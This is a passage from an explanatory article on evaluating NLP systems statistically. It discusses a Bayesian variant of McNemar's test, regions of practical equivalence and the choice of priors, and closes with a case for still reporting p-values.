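Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found that a significant gain on one test set predicted a gain on another when both sets came from the same source. But for programs that analyse sentence structure, a gain on *Wall Street Journal* articles reliably predicted a gain on the more varied Brown corpus only when the p-value was below 0.00125. The p-value and the noise share don't account for this uncertainty, because both are based on the assumption that the test items resemble the ones that matter.

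### A Bayesian version of McNemar's test

The noise-share formula uses Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability distribution for an unknown quantity (the prior) and updates it with data to get a new distribution (the posterior). Williams recommends a Bayesian version of McNemar's test, in which the unknown quantity is φ, the probability that a disagreement is an error by A. If every value of φ is equally likely beforehand and the disagreements split *b* to *c*, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters *b* + 1 and *c* + 1.

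For the 30–10 split, the posterior probability that A has the higher error rate is 99.93%. The one-sided exact p-value is 0.0011, so with this prior the Bayesian answer is almost the same as the ordinary one. The main difference comes from adding a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. Williams calls one system better in practice only if at least 95% of the posterior lies beyond the region on the side favoring that system, and calls the two equivalent only if at least 95% lies inside it. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

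Williams compares a language model with a graph neural network at recognising natural sentences that mix two languages. On 1,000 Danish–English items, the network alone was right on 198 and the language model alone on 159. McNemar's test gives p = 0.045. But if the systems count as equivalent when φ, the probability that the network wins a disagreement, is between 0.45 and 0.55, the probability that the network is better in practice is only 57% and the probability that the two are equivalent is 43%, so the result is undecided. On Turkish–English, where the language model won 64 disagreements to 30, the probability that it is better in practice is 99.6%.

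The Danish–English conclusion depends on how Williams defines the region. The two systems disagree on 357 of the 1,000 items, so a φ of 0.55 corresponds to a difference in accuracy of 0.10 × 35.7%, or 3.6 percentage points. Few people would call systems 3.6 points apart equivalent. If the region extended 1 point in either direction, the probability that the network is better in practice would be about 94%, just short of 95%, rather than 57%. On a test set where two systems disagree on only 4% of items, the same limits for φ would correspond to 0.4 points. An experimenter should therefore define the region in percentage points, based on what the application needs.

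In the running example, a region of 1 point in either direction also leaves the result undecided, although p = 0.0016. If all differences are treated as equally likely beforehand, the probability that B is better by more than 1 point is about 94%. If t is 1 point, that probability is 79%.

### Is there still a case for p-values?

Williams prefers Bayesian methods partly because they reduce the problem of multiple comparisons, and cites Gelman, Hill and Yajima's argument that researchers who use them usually need not worry about it. That argument relies on a prior that pulls extreme results towards the rest. A prior that treats all differences as equally likely does not do this, because it amounts to an infinite t. The expected noise share is then always zero, and the best of ten equally good variants looks as good as it would with ordinary methods. A region of equivalence removes tiny differences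 but does not shrink large, lucky ones.

An informative prior corrects for luck, but people can disagree about which prior to use. In the running example, lowering t from 2 points to 0.5 raises the noise share from 9% to 62%. The developer of a new system and a sceptical reviewer might choose those two values in good faith, though both would get the same p-value from McNemar's test.

Significance tests also limit false alarms without assuming anything about how large real gains usually are. If a competition's organisers announce in advance that they will use an exact McNemar test at the 0.05 level, and the test items are independent, a system that is no better than its rival has at most a 5% chance of a significant result. A rule based on a posterior probability doesn't guarantee such a limit unless someone checks its false-alarm rate separately.

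These are good reasons to keep using p-values to decide whether there is convincing evidence of a difference, but not to estimate its size. A paper can serve both purposes by reporting the p-value, the gain and its standard error, and the number of variants the researchers tried. Readers can then calculate the noise share with whatever value of t they find plausible.
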